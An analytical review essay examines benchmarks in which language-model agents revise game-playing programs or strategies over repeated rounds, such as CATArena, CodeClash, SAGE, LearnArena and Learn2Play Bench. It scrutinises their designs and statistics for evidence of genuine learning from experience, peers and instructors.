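Fu and colleagues ran six models from 2025 in the same minimal harness, which had tools for editing files and running code: Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1, Doubao Seed 1.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder. A second group consisted of the best of these minimal agents and four commercial coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Coder. When Claude 4 Sonnet or DeepSeek V3.1 failed to produce any code three times in a row, they substituted an older model from the same company, so a series listed under one model's name may include code from two models.

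The revised version of the study adds two optimisation tasks to the four games. They come from OIBench, a set of programming-olympiad problems, and SWE-Perf, in which agents make real software run faster.

Some of the gains are large. In Gomoku, Gemini 2.5 Pro starts at 0.25 and improves with a slope of +0.156 per round, nearly half the scale over four rounds. Qwen3-Coder rises from 0.10 to 0.43 on OIBench. Both started low, though, and Gemini's early Gomoku results were as erratic as Claude's. Over the four repeats, Gemini's rank had a standard deviation of 1.50 in round 1 and 1.66 in round 2. Its steep slope comes from a single chain of four programs, and the first version of the study reported a slightly negative gain for the same agent.

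Gemini may have improved so much because it started with weak programs. In the first version, its Gomoku programs played random or nearly random moves, while most of its rivals' programs recognised patterns on the board and used minimax search, a standard method that looks ahead on the assumption that the opponent will make the best possible reply. Gemini could easily have improved by adopting these techniques once it received its rivals' code, but the slope alone doesn't show whether it did.

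At chess, most agents got worse. In the first version, five of the six minimal agents have negative gains and the sixth, DeepSeek, has a gain of zero. GPT-5's opening program scored only 0.38 against the other opening programs, losing more often than it won, yet GPT-5's average gain is −0.525. A later score can't fall below zero, so the opening program must have averaged at least 0.525 against the whole pool, and at least 0.56 against the programs from later rounds. It therefore did better against later programs than against the other opening programs, even though the agents had had more time to work on the later ones.

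Fu and colleagues describe sharp drops of this kind in all the games, usually in a middle round and usually followed by a recovery, and call them learning failures. Some may just be the result of broken code, since the researchers report that even commercial agents sometimes fail to deliver a program that runs. DeepSeek's chess player relied on Stockfish, a powerful existing chess program, but DeepSeek never managed to configure it, despite further attempts in later rounds, and scored zero throughout. This is in one sense a failure to learn, because the agent had several chances to notice the fault, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek understood more about chess by round 4. DeepSeek's four broken programs also gave every working program four automatic wins out of 23 matches, worth 0.17 points, so the differences between the working programs were compressed into the rest of the scale.

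Another experiment shows how much the programming matters. Each agent wrote its player in Python, JavaScript and Go, although a good strategy is the same in any language. Claude 4 Sonnet's Gomoku player scored 1.00 in Python and 0.25 in both JavaScript and Go. GPT-5's scored 1.00 in Go, 0.50 in Python and zero in JavaScript.

Commercial harnesses raised starting scores, but their effect on slopes is less clear. The first version relied on thin evidence when it attributed stronger learning to the commercial agents. The commercial and minimal agents played separate tournaments, so their scores are not on a common scale, and the one minimal agent that entered the commercial tournament tied with Gemini CLI for the best average rank in learning. A better harness seems to help an agent write a working program the first time, but it is unclear whether it helps with the fourth.

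Fu and colleagues extended two tasks, Gomoku and OIBench, to seven rounds, and in both the gains faded after about round 4. In Gomoku, the scoring method doesn't explain this, because global scores would keep rising by equal steps, however many rounds there were, if each generation of programs kept beating all the earlier ones. Flat scores therefore mean that new programs had stopped reliably beating old ones. The agents may have run out of ideas or reached the limit of what they could program in one round.

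### Altered rules and remembered methods

To make memorised play less useful, Fu and colleagues also ran every game with changed rules. The variants include the shuffled chess and swapped poker hands mentioned earlier, a Gomoku board with forbidden points, and a bridge game in which players exchange cards. The first version of the study gives these starting scores under the standard and altered rules.

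| Backbone | Gomoku | Hold'em | Bridge | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.88 → 0.78 | 0.58 → 0.13 | 0.79 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.23 → 0.38 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.10 | 0.00 → 0.10 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.33 → 0.72 | 0.04 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.45 | 0.58 → 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 0.48 → 0.76 | 0.16 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.45 |
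| Qwen3-Coder | 0.85 → 0.36 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.65 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.80 |

The order changes a lot, especially in Hold'em, where GPT-5 and Claude trade places. Fu and colleagues measure how well an agent generalises by the difference between its two scores. But every win for one program is a loss for another, so each column has the same total under both sets of rules (3 in the paired games and 1 in Hold'em, apart from rounding). If all six agents had played far worse under the new rules, their average change would still have been zero, so the measure can show only how well an agent coped compared with the others.

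The altered rules also block only some of the ways memory can help. A memorized opening is useless when the pieces start in different places, but minimax search works as well as before once the agent has built the new rules into it. Most of the agents' chess programs used minimax with a formula for valuing pieces and positions, a combination that will have appeared many times in any backbone's training data.

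To measure learning across rounds, Fu and colleagues correlated the round number with the average global score of all agents. Under standard rules, the correlation is 0.75 in Hold'em, 0.42 in Gomoku, 0.24 in bridge and −0.74 in chess. Under altered rules, it is lower in every game. They conclude that agents improve together in simple games and struggle in hard ones, and that the altered games are harder. The correlations are consistent with this, but over four rounds a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and none of these does.

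Fu and colleagues also tested whether the agents' programs play as the backbones would. They took 80 to 100 positions from each game and had both the programs and the backbones, playing directly, choose the next move. In most games, the programs chose much like other programs and the backbones much like other backbones, but a program often disagreed with the backbone that had written it. In Bridge, there was little agreement within or between the two groups.

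Fu and colleagues also had programs play against the language models that wrote them, with the models choosing each move directly. Claude 4 Sonnet's program won every Gomoku game against Claude 4 Sonnet and scored 0.88 at chess, but lost every time at Hold'em. GPT-5's program lost to GPT-5 in all three games and won every match at bridge. Some pairings lasted only four games, and the researchers treat them as a qualitative check. Still, a rising curve in CATArena is evidence that an agent got better at writing game programs. The same model might have improved more, less or not at all at playing move by move.

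### What agents do with fifteen rounds of logs

CATArena's scores don't show why an agent fails to improve. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) looked for reasons in what agents did between matches. Its tournaments last 15 rounds, and in each round an agent has up to 30 turns to edit its code before the programs compete. The six arenas are BattleSnake, where snakes try to survive on a grid; RoboCode, where tanks fight; Core War, where programs try to disable one another in shared memory; no-limit poker; Halite; and RobotRumble. Eight models from 2025 played one-on-one, with ten tournaments for each pair in each arena, or 1,680 in all.

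The agents can't see their rivals' code, and their context doesn't carry over between rounds. To keep information for later rounds, an agent has to write it into its own code folder. The harness also copies the match logs there after each round, but the agent doesn't have to read them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, winning 69.9 per cent of its tournaments, followed by GPT-5 and o3. These results measure performance rather than learning. Yang and colleagues also plot win rates by round, which rise over the course of a tournament for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fall for GPT-5. But these are wins over opponents' programs from the same round, so GPT-5 may have improved throughout, but more slowly than its opponents.

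Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the agents' transcripts and judge whether anything an agent had seen could justify the changes it made. Three of the researchers labelled 100 transcripts by hand to validate the judge. Every model except the two Claude Sonnets made unjustified edits in more than 65 per cent of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80 per cent. Many agents only read the first lines of one log file or calculated their last win rate. Some then explained a defeat using the opening moves of a game, before anything decisive had happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported reasons for losing in 17 per cent of rounds overall and 46 per cent in BattleSnake.

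Agents also often left their changes untested, although the prompt suggested playing the new version against the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56 per cent of rounds and GPT-5 in 50 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in only about one round in five.

o3 finished third even though it edited only about 51 lines per round, an eighth of what the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed, and its edits were the least connected to evidence. An agent can evidently do well in this kind of tournament by writing a good program early and leaving most of it alone.

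The number of files in an agent's folder grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas in a human project it soon levels off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never used 18 of them after the round in which it made them. GPT-5 created 21 and never reused 15. Many files had names such as "analyze_round_13_v2.py" and were left over from analyses that the agent had restarted from scratch. The folder is the agent's only memory, so the agent has to search through this clutter to find its earlier conclusions. The clutter did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from winning, and Yang and colleagues found no correlation between how agents edited and how often they won.

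Yang and colleagues also report that agents rarely recover from defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss, and o3 won 65 per cent overall and 26 per cent after a loss. They take this as a sign that models can't rethink a failing strategy, but differences in opponents' strength could also explain it. If a model never changed its program, and won 95 per cent of rounds against seven tenths of its opponents and 15 per cent against the rest, it would win 71 per cent overall but only 25 per cent after a loss, because most of its losses would come against the stronger group. Agents that adapted no faster than their rivals would produce the same pattern.

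In a smaller test using Core War, three models could read the opponent's code from the previous round. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points to 74.6 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.5. GPT-5 gained the most although it looked at the code in only 12.8 per cent of rounds, compared with 99.3 per cent for Claude. Because the three models played one another, any gain by one had to come from the other two, so win shares don't show whether access to opponents' code improved all the models' programs.

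### Opponents that stay the same

Programs written by humans provide a fixed scale. Yang and colleagues ranked 58 of them into a ladder for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. Each model moved up the ladder one program at a time, playing seven rounds against each and keeping its code from one opponent to the next. No model finished either ladder. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against an expert's program.

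It is hard to tell how far up the ladders the models got, because Yang and colleagues are inconsistent about which end is the top. They treat the highest number as the best result, which puts GPT-5 mini almost at the top, at 57 of 58 in RobotRumble and 260 of 264 in Core War, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well behind at 43 and 205. But they also report that the ladders broadly agree with the main ranking. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of these models in the main tournament, so the two agree only if rank 1 is the strongest human program. Claude would then have had 42 human programs above it in RobotRumble, which fits better with their conclusion that a substantial gap remains.

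Several designs from 2026 also use fixed opponents. In *RevengeBench* (2026), an agent revises its program over five rounds of 30 simulated games each, against a target program that never changes. One group of agents gets only the rules of the game. A second also gets a reconstruction of the target's code, worked out from its behaviour, and a third gets the real code. Because the target is fixed, agents could win with tricks that would fail if it changed slightly, so the prompt discourages them.

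*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) describes how a fixed set of tests, such as a fixed opponent, becomes unreliable as strategies improve, until progress stalls. Its system, FAMOU, updates the tests as the programs develop. In a capture-the-flag game for teams of three boats, FAMOU beat two similar systems and won 61.7 per cent of its matches against opponents it had not met before. FAMOU is an evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes changes to many programs and the search keeps the promising ones. Its gains come from the search as much as from the language model, so they are weak evidence about how an agent learns from its own record.

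*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (October 2026) bases its Agents for Agents Arena on a yearly programming competition. The organisers publish a new game each year, and contestants write programs to play it and improve them through matches they choose. Agents follow the same process against the archived human programs, and may revise their supporting software as well as the game-playing program. The archive lets later models face the same opponents, which CATArena's pool can't do. But as with the Jericho adventures, some of the games have been public for years, so an agent's backbone model may have encountered them in training.

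## Learning from other agents

When an agent in a group improves, it may have learned from its peers, or the group may simply have made more attempts, one of which turned out well. If an agent never learns and its scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five attempts will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above its mean score. Five such agents will therefore tend to produce a better top score than one agent playing once, even if none of them reads what the others wrote. If the other four then copy the best attempt, all five may improve, but a single agent with five attempts could have done the same with its own best one.

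### A lone agent with the whole group's budget

Pan and colleagues designed SAGE, published in June 2026, to rule out extra attempts as an explanation. They used five agents from different model families: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a Doubao model from ByteDance. In the group condition, the agents work on the same task over several rounds, and each can read the records of all five. In the solitary condition, one agent can read only its own records but gets as many attempts as the whole group. If five agents make ten attempts each, the lone agent makes 50.

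This matched budget shows whether it is better to run five different agents that share their records or one agent five times as often. It is also a demanding test of peer learning, because the lone agent gets five times as much practice as any member of the group. Extra attempts therefore can't explain why a group member does better than the lone agent. A member that does no better may still have learned from its peers, but no more than it would have from the practice it missed.

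The group also contains models of different strengths. A weak agent that reads a strong agent's game sees better play than its own record may ever contain. This is a benefit of being in a group, but it doesn't show that agents of equal ability would gain from sharing.

*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) compares teams of identical agents with mixed teams, using a weak and a strong model on several benchmarks. When identical agents each scored 20 to 50 points alone, organising them as a group added at most 8.3 points to what they gained by revising their own methods. Competition between members helped mixed teams in which one model scored in that range and the other scored 50 to 70. A very weak member lowered the team's score below what the strong model achieved alone. On OfficeQA Pro, the weak model scored 2.7 alone and the strong one 28.5, while the best mixed team scored only 21.5.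 These patterns are tentative, since some are based on only one or two teams.

### Gains for some agents and a loss for another

In machine learning research, Pan and colleagues did not confirm a benefit from peers, but their test could only have detected a large one. To save money, they used a single research task, chosen at random, with five group runs and five solitary runs. If the ten runs are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between group and solitary runs extends about 1.5 times the standard deviation of a single run in each direction. Two of the participating models, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2.5, were also the judges, so any bias towards their own writing style would affect the scores too.

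The results in the trading game DrugWars were clearer. Access to the same pool of records helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4, which did better in the group than alone, but harmed Kimi-K2.5, which did worse.

A DrugWars game lasts 30 days. The player starts with $5,000 in cash and $5,000 of debt, and trades six goods in six places. Prices are the same everywhere on a given day, so moving goods earns nothing unless prices change on the way. Each round's random seed determines the prices and chance events, which are the same for all agents in that round. An agent can't simply repeat a winning list of trades from an earlier round with a different seed, but it can still learn how the game works from an old record. For instance, it might learn that goods left unsold on the last day don't count towards the main score, or that debt grows by 4 per cent a day while the bank pays only 3.

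Pan and colleagues conclude from all their results that the strongest agent did no better with peers than alone, while some agents that had stopped improving alone made large gains with peers. This is plausible, but regression to the mean and the greater room for improvement among weaker agents could explain part of the pattern.

### What the agents share

Pan and colleagues also varied what agents in DrugWars could see of earlier play. Averaging their results over the agents gives the following scores.

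| What the agent receives | Average score | Gain over nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The best trace, a record of one strong game | 55.4 | +27.2 |
| The leaderboard | 43.4 | +15.2 |
| The full history | 38.6 | +10.4 |
| A summary | 33.0 | +4.8 |
| Nothing | 28.2 | – |

Agents did better with the best single trace than with the full history, although the full history contains more information. Pan and colleagues say that selected traces and summaries often do better than raw logs, and infer that agents gain from abstraction rather than from the amount they read. The averages support only part of this. The best trace is a selection, not an abstraction. The summary was the only condition in which a model distilled lessons from the records, and it scored below the full history.

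The summary may have done badly because of how the experimenters produced it. GPT-5.4 wrote it from at most 60,000 characters of material, with no more than 10,000 from any one source section, and the agents received nothing else from earlier rounds. A single game can run to 500 actions, so the material may have left out much of the play. A summary of the best trace alone would have been a fairer test of abstraction.

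It is surprising that the leaderboard came second, because it lists results but no strategies. An agent can learn from it how much money a good game brings in, which might encourage the agent to take more risks. The differences between the leaderboard, the full history and the summary could also be due to chance, in which case their ranking means little.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 8.7 with the full history and 15.5 with no history, yet it was one of the two agents that gained from the group in the main comparison. These findings are compatible because the main comparison uses a different baseline, which is DeepSeek's score with a long record of its own games. For example, if it scored 15 with no history, 9 with the group's history and 5 with its own, the main comparison would show a 4-point gain from the group, even though DeepSeek did best with no history.

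DeepSeek may cope badly with long histories of any kind. The harness began cutting DeepSeek's context at 96,000 tokens, compared with 224,000 for GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and Doubao and about a million for Gemini. DeepSeek might therefore see only parts of a history that fits in Gemini's context. Chance is another possible explanation. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by adding a no-memory control to the main comparison and giving every agent the same context limit.

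Choosing records by score is also risky, because a high score can come from unsound play. Pan and colleagues warn that agents may imitate peers whose methods are brittle or unsafe, and recommend checking reused strategies outside the benchmark.

### A different model behind a familiar name

In a competitive game, an agent can use its rivals' records to become a better player or to exploit one rival's habits. To separate the two in the board game Splendor, Pan and colleagues kept a player's familiar name but changed the model behind it. An agent that had planned around the old model's habits should then lose some of its advantage, while one that had become better at Splendor in general should keep it. The comparison has to account for the new model's strength, since a weaker model would be easier to beat under any name. Agents could consult the records only before a game, so they had to prepare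 any such plan in advance.

The paper gives two different accounts of the outcome. Its abstract says that agents improve generally "rather than developing opponent-specific strategies", but the body describes a strategy aimed at one opponent. Both could be true if most of the improvement was general and one agent was an exception, though the abstract would then be too sweeping. A single case shows that agents can develop such strategies, but not that they often do.

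The Splendor league also provides limited evidence about any one pair of agents. In each round, the five agents play five games, with a different agent sitting out each time, so each pair meets in three games per round and 48 over the 16 rounds. If each game is an independent even chance, the 95 per cent interval around one agent's win rate against the other is plus or minus 14 percentage points. For a change in that rate between the first and last eight rounds, the interval is plus or minus 28 points. An agent could therefore develop a modest advantage over one rival without it being detectable in the results.

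### Own logs against rivals' code

Fu and colleagues made a smaller comparison within CATArena, where agents rewrite a program between rounds. Each of the six minimal agents wrote two versions of its second program, one with access to only the logs of its own program and the other with access to its rivals' code as well. Both versions are a single revision of the same first program, so the number of attempts is equal. They ran this comparison on Gomoku and on the programming problems of OIBench.

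| Backbone | Gomoku: first program | Own logs | Own logs and rivals' code | OIBench: first program | Own logs | Own logs and rivals' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.814 | 0.520 | 0.951 | 0.318 | 0.204 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.363 | 0.265 | 0.333 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.000 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.716 | 0.039 | 0.598 | 0.408 | 0.458 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.225 | 0.794 | 0.118 | 0.403 | 0.346 | 0.301 |
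| GPT-5 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.020 | 0.413 | 0.470 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.618 | 0.101 | 0.084 | 0.398 |

Fu and colleagues label four of the twelve cases as helped by the agent's own logs, three by rivals' code, and five by neither. They conclude that most of the models rely mainly on their own logs to improve, and that only Claude and Qwen can make good use of rivals' code. A difference of four cases to three is weak evidence for this conclusion.

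Both observed success counts are lower than chance alone would produce on average. If feedback had no effect and an agent's three scores differed only by luck, the version written from the agent's own logs would beat the first program in half of the twelve cases (six), and the version written with rivals' code would be the best of the three in a third (four).

The labels also don't follow the stated definition, under which rivals' code helps whenever the program written with it beats the one written from the model's own logs alone. DeepSeek and Doubao meet that condition in Gomoku, which would raise the count from three to five. Fu and colleagues seem to have left them out because neither model's new program beat its first one. Doubao was left out even though its program scored 0.598 with rivals' code and 0.039 without it.

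In Gomoku, the agents' first programs scored 0.575 on average. Programs revised using the agents' own logs averaged 0.485, and those revised using rivals' code as well averaged 0.440. The 18 scores average 0.500, as they would if all the programs had played in one pool, so the groups are comparable. On average, agents would have scored higher by keeping their first program. The same is true in OIBench, where the corresponding averages are 0.290, 0.278 and 0.255.

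The OIBench average with rivals' code is low because DeepSeek and Doubao both scored zero. The other four agents averaged 0.383, compared with 0.276 when they had only their own logs. Rivals' code looks useful if the two zeros are left out, but they should count if reading so much extra code caused them.

Doubao's failure also affected its published learning score. Its first OIBench score in this comparison matches the one in the main run, so the zero probably comes from round 2 of that run. Doubao's slope in the main run, +0.041 per round, reflects a recovery from that zero rather than steady learning. With a start of 0.408 and a zero in round 2, the slope implies that the last two scores had a weighted average of about 0.41, the level at which Doubao began. If it had also scored 0.408 in round 2, its slope would have been about zero.

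Qwen3-Coder's OIBench result is the best evidence for peer learning in the table. Its score rose from 0.101 to 0.398 with access to rivals' code but fell to 0.084 without it, and OIBench has no opponents whose strength could change the score. Access to rivals' code explains most of the model's rise to 0.43 over the main run. But the agents can see each other's solutions as they revise their own, so Qwen could have gained this much by adopting a better solution, without getting better at solving new problems. A held-out test on problems that no rival had solved would show whether it had improved at solving new ones.

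Fu and colleagues never gave an agent its rivals' code without its own logs, because they expected this to reduce agents to blind imitation. If an agent had done better with the code alone than with both, that would have shown that both together were too much material for it.

### Copying, standing still and starting again

To see what agents did with the code, Fu and colleagues compared each second-round program with the agent's own first program and with the most similar first program by a rival. They measured similarity in the games by whether the programs chose the same moves in endgame positions, and in the optimisation tasks by CodeBLEU, a standard score for overlap in the text and structure of code.

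They describe extreme patterns as failures. In Hold'em, Doubao and DeepSeek dropped their own logic and copied a rival. In Gomoku, DeepSeek kept its program nearly unchanged despite poor results. Other agents wrote programs that resembled neither their own earlier programs nor their rivals', and these programs were unstable.

Most programs were about as similar to a rival's program as to the agent's own earlier work, which Fu and colleagues interpret as a balanced use of both. The measure can't establish that, because if all the first programs used much the same method, an agent's second program could resemble both its first and a rival's even if the agent never looked at the rival's code. The measure also counts only the most similar of five rivals, which makes a close match by chance more likely. In poker, where a program mostly chooses between folding, calling and raising, two unrelated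 programs will often make the same move.

Copying brought little benefit in Hold'em, where Doubao's slope over the four rounds was −0.011 and DeepSeek's was +0.006. Keeping the same approach was less clearly a mistake. DeepSeek's Gomoku score fell from 0.363 to 0.333 after it saw its rivals' code, but the average drop for the six agents was larger.

The development logs contain a better example of peer learning. In Hold'em, Claude searched the tournament reports for win statistics, identified the most successful rivals and studied how aggressively they bet. It then replaced a simple formula with a strategy that accounted for its opponents' behaviour. Claude had the steepest Hold'em slope of the six, at +0.072, though one example can't show that the borrowed ideas caused it.

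If agents widely copied good ideas, their scores should become more alike. Fu and colleagues report that the spread of scores narrowed in Hold'em and bridge (correlations between round number and spread of −0.81 and −0.82) but widened in the two optimisation tasks. They attribute the narrowing to weak agents imitating strong ones, which is possible in the tournaments because everyone's code is open. But agents could also read one another's solutions in the optimisation tasks, so open code can't explain the difference. The spread also widened in chess. The correlations are very uncertain because they cover only four rounds.

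### Learning from an instructor

Another agent can also help by giving advice. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) divides learning into learning from an instructor, from concepts and from experience. Its benchmark, LearnArena, combines all three in eight two-player games, including checkers, Stratego and a game of deception.

The model under test always plays against Qwen2.5-32B. Before each game, it chooses three of its earlier games and sends them to its opponent, which suggests improvements, so that the model can learn from an instructor. The model also receives a short summary of the rules, written by Qwen2.5-32B, from which it can learn concepts. It then analyses the three games itself, to learn from experience. Hu and colleagues report each model's average win rate over 20 matches in each game.

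GPT-4o came first. The text gives its average as 0.70 and the results table gives 0.75, but its eight individual results average 0.77. Qwen3-14B came second with 0.60, and the other eight models, all released in 2024 or 2025, scored between 0.34 and 0.51.

A win rate reached with help does not separate what a model learned from how well it could already play. GPT-4o might have beaten Qwen2.5-32B just as often without advice, and the main results include no unaided games for comparison. They also average over all the matches, which hides any improvement from one match to the next. LearnArena therefore measures how well a model plays with help and has no score for learning.

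With help, Qwen2.5-32B averaged a win rate of 0.51 against an unaided copy of itself. Without the win rate between two unaided copies for comparison, this could mean anything from no benefit to a large one, because equal players need not each win half their games. At noughts and crosses, its win rate was only 0.09, probably because most of the games were draws.

Hu and colleagues do have such baselines in separate tests on similar games, where they add one kind of help at a time. With three past games to read, Qwen2.5-32B's win rate against itself rose from 0.6 to 0.8 in Stratego and from 0.6 to 0.9 in the deception game. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's win rate fell from 0.30 to 0.11 in checkers and from 0.45 to 0.20 in Stratego. Rules and strategy advice also lowered the small model's results in every game, while the 14B and 32B models mostly benefited. LearnArena's ranking therefore mixes the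 effects of help, which vary by model, with differences in unaided skill.

With 20 matches in each condition, the rise in Stratego is from 12 wins to 16, which could easily be luck. LearnArena's own figures are harder to assess because some must come from a different number of games. Win rates such as 0.11, 0.61 and 0.89 are impossible with 20 matches, even if a draw counts as half a win. Hu and colleagues also describe the matches as independent, but they aren't if a model studies its earlier games before each new one.

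Qwen2.5-32B is both the instructor and the opponent, so it can describe its own weaknesses to the model that is about to play it. A model that follows this advice may learn to beat Qwen2.5-32B without learning much about the game. A strong model may also get little from a weaker model's advice. Using an independent instructor and a separate set of opponents would remove both problems.

Hu and colleagues test instruction more directly in mathematics, where they train one model on another's worked solutions. Learners that could also ask one question about each solution and receive an explanation did better than learners that saw only the solutions. With Qwen2.5-72B as the instructor, Qwen2.5-32B improved by 25.7 per cent over its accuracy before training on one benchmark when it could ask questions, and by 18.2 per cent when it couldn't. But the questions produced more training text for each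 problem, so the advantage may come from the extra text rather than from asking. As with groups of agents, the comparison needs a matched budget.

To support their claim that LearnArena measures something new, Hu and colleagues compare its ranking of models with rankings from nine existing benchmarks. The two highest correlations, with a test of instruction following and a test of general knowledge, are both 0.66, and several others are near zero. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so most of these correlations are too uncertain to interpret. The correlations would probably also be low if LearnArena measured only skill at board and word games.

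### Advice with a control

*SocialGym* (2026) has a better design for testing whether written advice helps. It uses social games, including some where certain players have secret roles. In a method called SPARTAN, a model plays a game, reflects on the record and writes a playbook of more than a thousand words. One side then plays with the playbook against the same model without it. The experimenters compare the result with games from the same initial deals in which neither side has advice, which cancels out most of the difference in skill and luck.

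A long text might change how a model plays regardless of its content, so *SocialGym* also tests advice that doesn't come from play. In one control, a model writes general advice on social games without seeing any rules or records. Another uses everyday social advice. Neither had a clear average effect, since both intervals included zero. This makes it less likely that a playbook helps merely because it is a long text, but showing that it beats the controls would require an interval for the difference between their effects.

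*Social Intelligence in Verifiable Games* (2026), a draft of the same work, reports that GPT-5-mini's playbooks helped the weaker side in hidden-role games. The playbooks also carried over to other games and to weaker models, which makes them a form of peer learning. Repeating the method with Qwen3-32B produced almost no benefit except in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Qwen may have written poor playbooks or failed to follow good ones. Since weaker models benefited from GPT-5-mini's advice, writing a useful lesson may be harder than using one. Testing this would require giving each model the other's playbook.

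## Repeated play in games with hidden rules

Written advice about a familiar game may help an agent only by triggering knowledge that its underlying language model already has from training. Learn2Play Bench, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, removes most of that doubt by using new games, and an agent can find out how they work only by playing them.

Ten of the twenty games are fixed, so every episode repeats the same map, recipes or puzzle. The other ten keep the same rule but change the situation between episodes. Games last five episodes, except for the five that agents found hardest in a pilot, which last ten and count three times as much in the averages. Each agent plays every game in three trials and starts each trial with no memory of the others. A score of 100 is the best possible result, or a reference value in games where the designers could not establish the maximum.

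### Inferring a king's tastes

In Poisoner, one of the reshuffled games, the player tries to poison a king at three banquets per episode. Each banquet has a different menu of eight dishes, and the player serves one of them. The score is the share of the three banquets at which the king eats the dish. His tastes stay the same at every banquet. In the version used for scoring, he eats only dishes that are spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet. Sourness, saltiness and temperature make no difference.

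An agent learns little from a refusal, because the king refuses any dish that fails even one of his five conditions, and every menu includes a decoy that meets four of them. It learns more from an accepted dish. Suppose each of the eight traits is either present or absent. Once the king eats a dish, that dish must meet all his conditions, which leaves 256 possible combinations of conditions. If he later eats a dish that differs in sourness, sourness can't matter, and the number halves. A refusal is most useful when the dish differs from an accepted one in a single trait, because that trait must then be essential.

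In one recorded trial, Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king ate in the first two episodes and concluded that sourness didn't matter. When he ate a dish that was not hot, the agent ruled out temperature and tested saltiness next. In a GPT-5 Mini trial, the agent served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in episodes 2, 3 and 5, although the king had both eaten and refused dishes in that position.

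If each menu has one acceptable dish, an agent that picks at random averages 12.5. Without memory, Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini both averaged 13.3. Claude Opus 5.5, which could consult its earlier play, averaged 73.4 and reached 100 in every trial.

### Eleven backbones in the same harness

Li and colleagues ran eleven language models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness in which the model can write files and run programs. The agent plays all the episodes of a trial in one session, so it can look back at earlier episodes. In the results below, the peak is the best score in each trial, averaged over trials, and the mean is the average score over all episodes.

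| Backbone | Peak | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 | +5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | +4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 | +2.47 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | +3.71 |
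| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 | +3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 | +3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.83 |

GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, comes last on all four measures. Claude Opus 5.5 leads in peak and mean, while Qwen 3.8 Max leads in gain and slope. Li and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring model does not necessarily improve the most.

The difference in performance between these two models is much better established than the difference in learning. Opus 5.5's mean is 9.9 points higher than Qwen's, with a standard error of about 2.3 based on the spread between trials. Qwen's gain is only 2.2 points larger than Opus 5.5's, with a standard error of about 3.4. Another three trials could easily put Opus 5.5 ahead on gain as well. These standard errors don't include the uncertainty from the choice of the twenty games.

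### Scores that drift without learning

In the no-memory control, the gains of Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini stayed close to zero, but Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1 points. That loss is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

Part of the cause is the order of the reshuffled instances. Every agent meets the same sequence in every trial, so if the later instances are harder, scores fall in all three trials. In Roommates, the player divides nine tenants among three rooms, trying to group those who get on well. Opus 5 without memory had a gain of −64.3 in all three trials, and so did Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini with a memory method that stores only successful play. Chance is very unlikely to explain nine identical gains. The models probably chose much the same obvious arrangement in most episodes, and it suited the early tenants better than the later ones.

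Roommates accounts for 2.1 points of Opus 5's loss, and RedEye, a fixed game about rescuing a ship's passengers, accounts for another 2.2. RedEye's results varied so much between trials that chance could explain the drop. More trials would reduce the error from RedEye but not the error from Roommates, which the experimenters could remove only by changing the order of the instances between trials.

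The control also changes how the two stronger models compare. When the harness gave them the raw history of earlier episodes, Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points and Opus 5 gained 11.4, so Kimi K3 looks like the better learner. Relative to each model's own control, the gains are 16.6 and 16.5 points. The close agreement is partly luck, and the subtraction is only approximate, because harder instances may lower an agent's score less once it knows the rules. The same correction isn't possible for the eleven backbones in the previous table, because Li and colleagues did not run OpenCode with its memory wiped.

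### Ways of keeping experience

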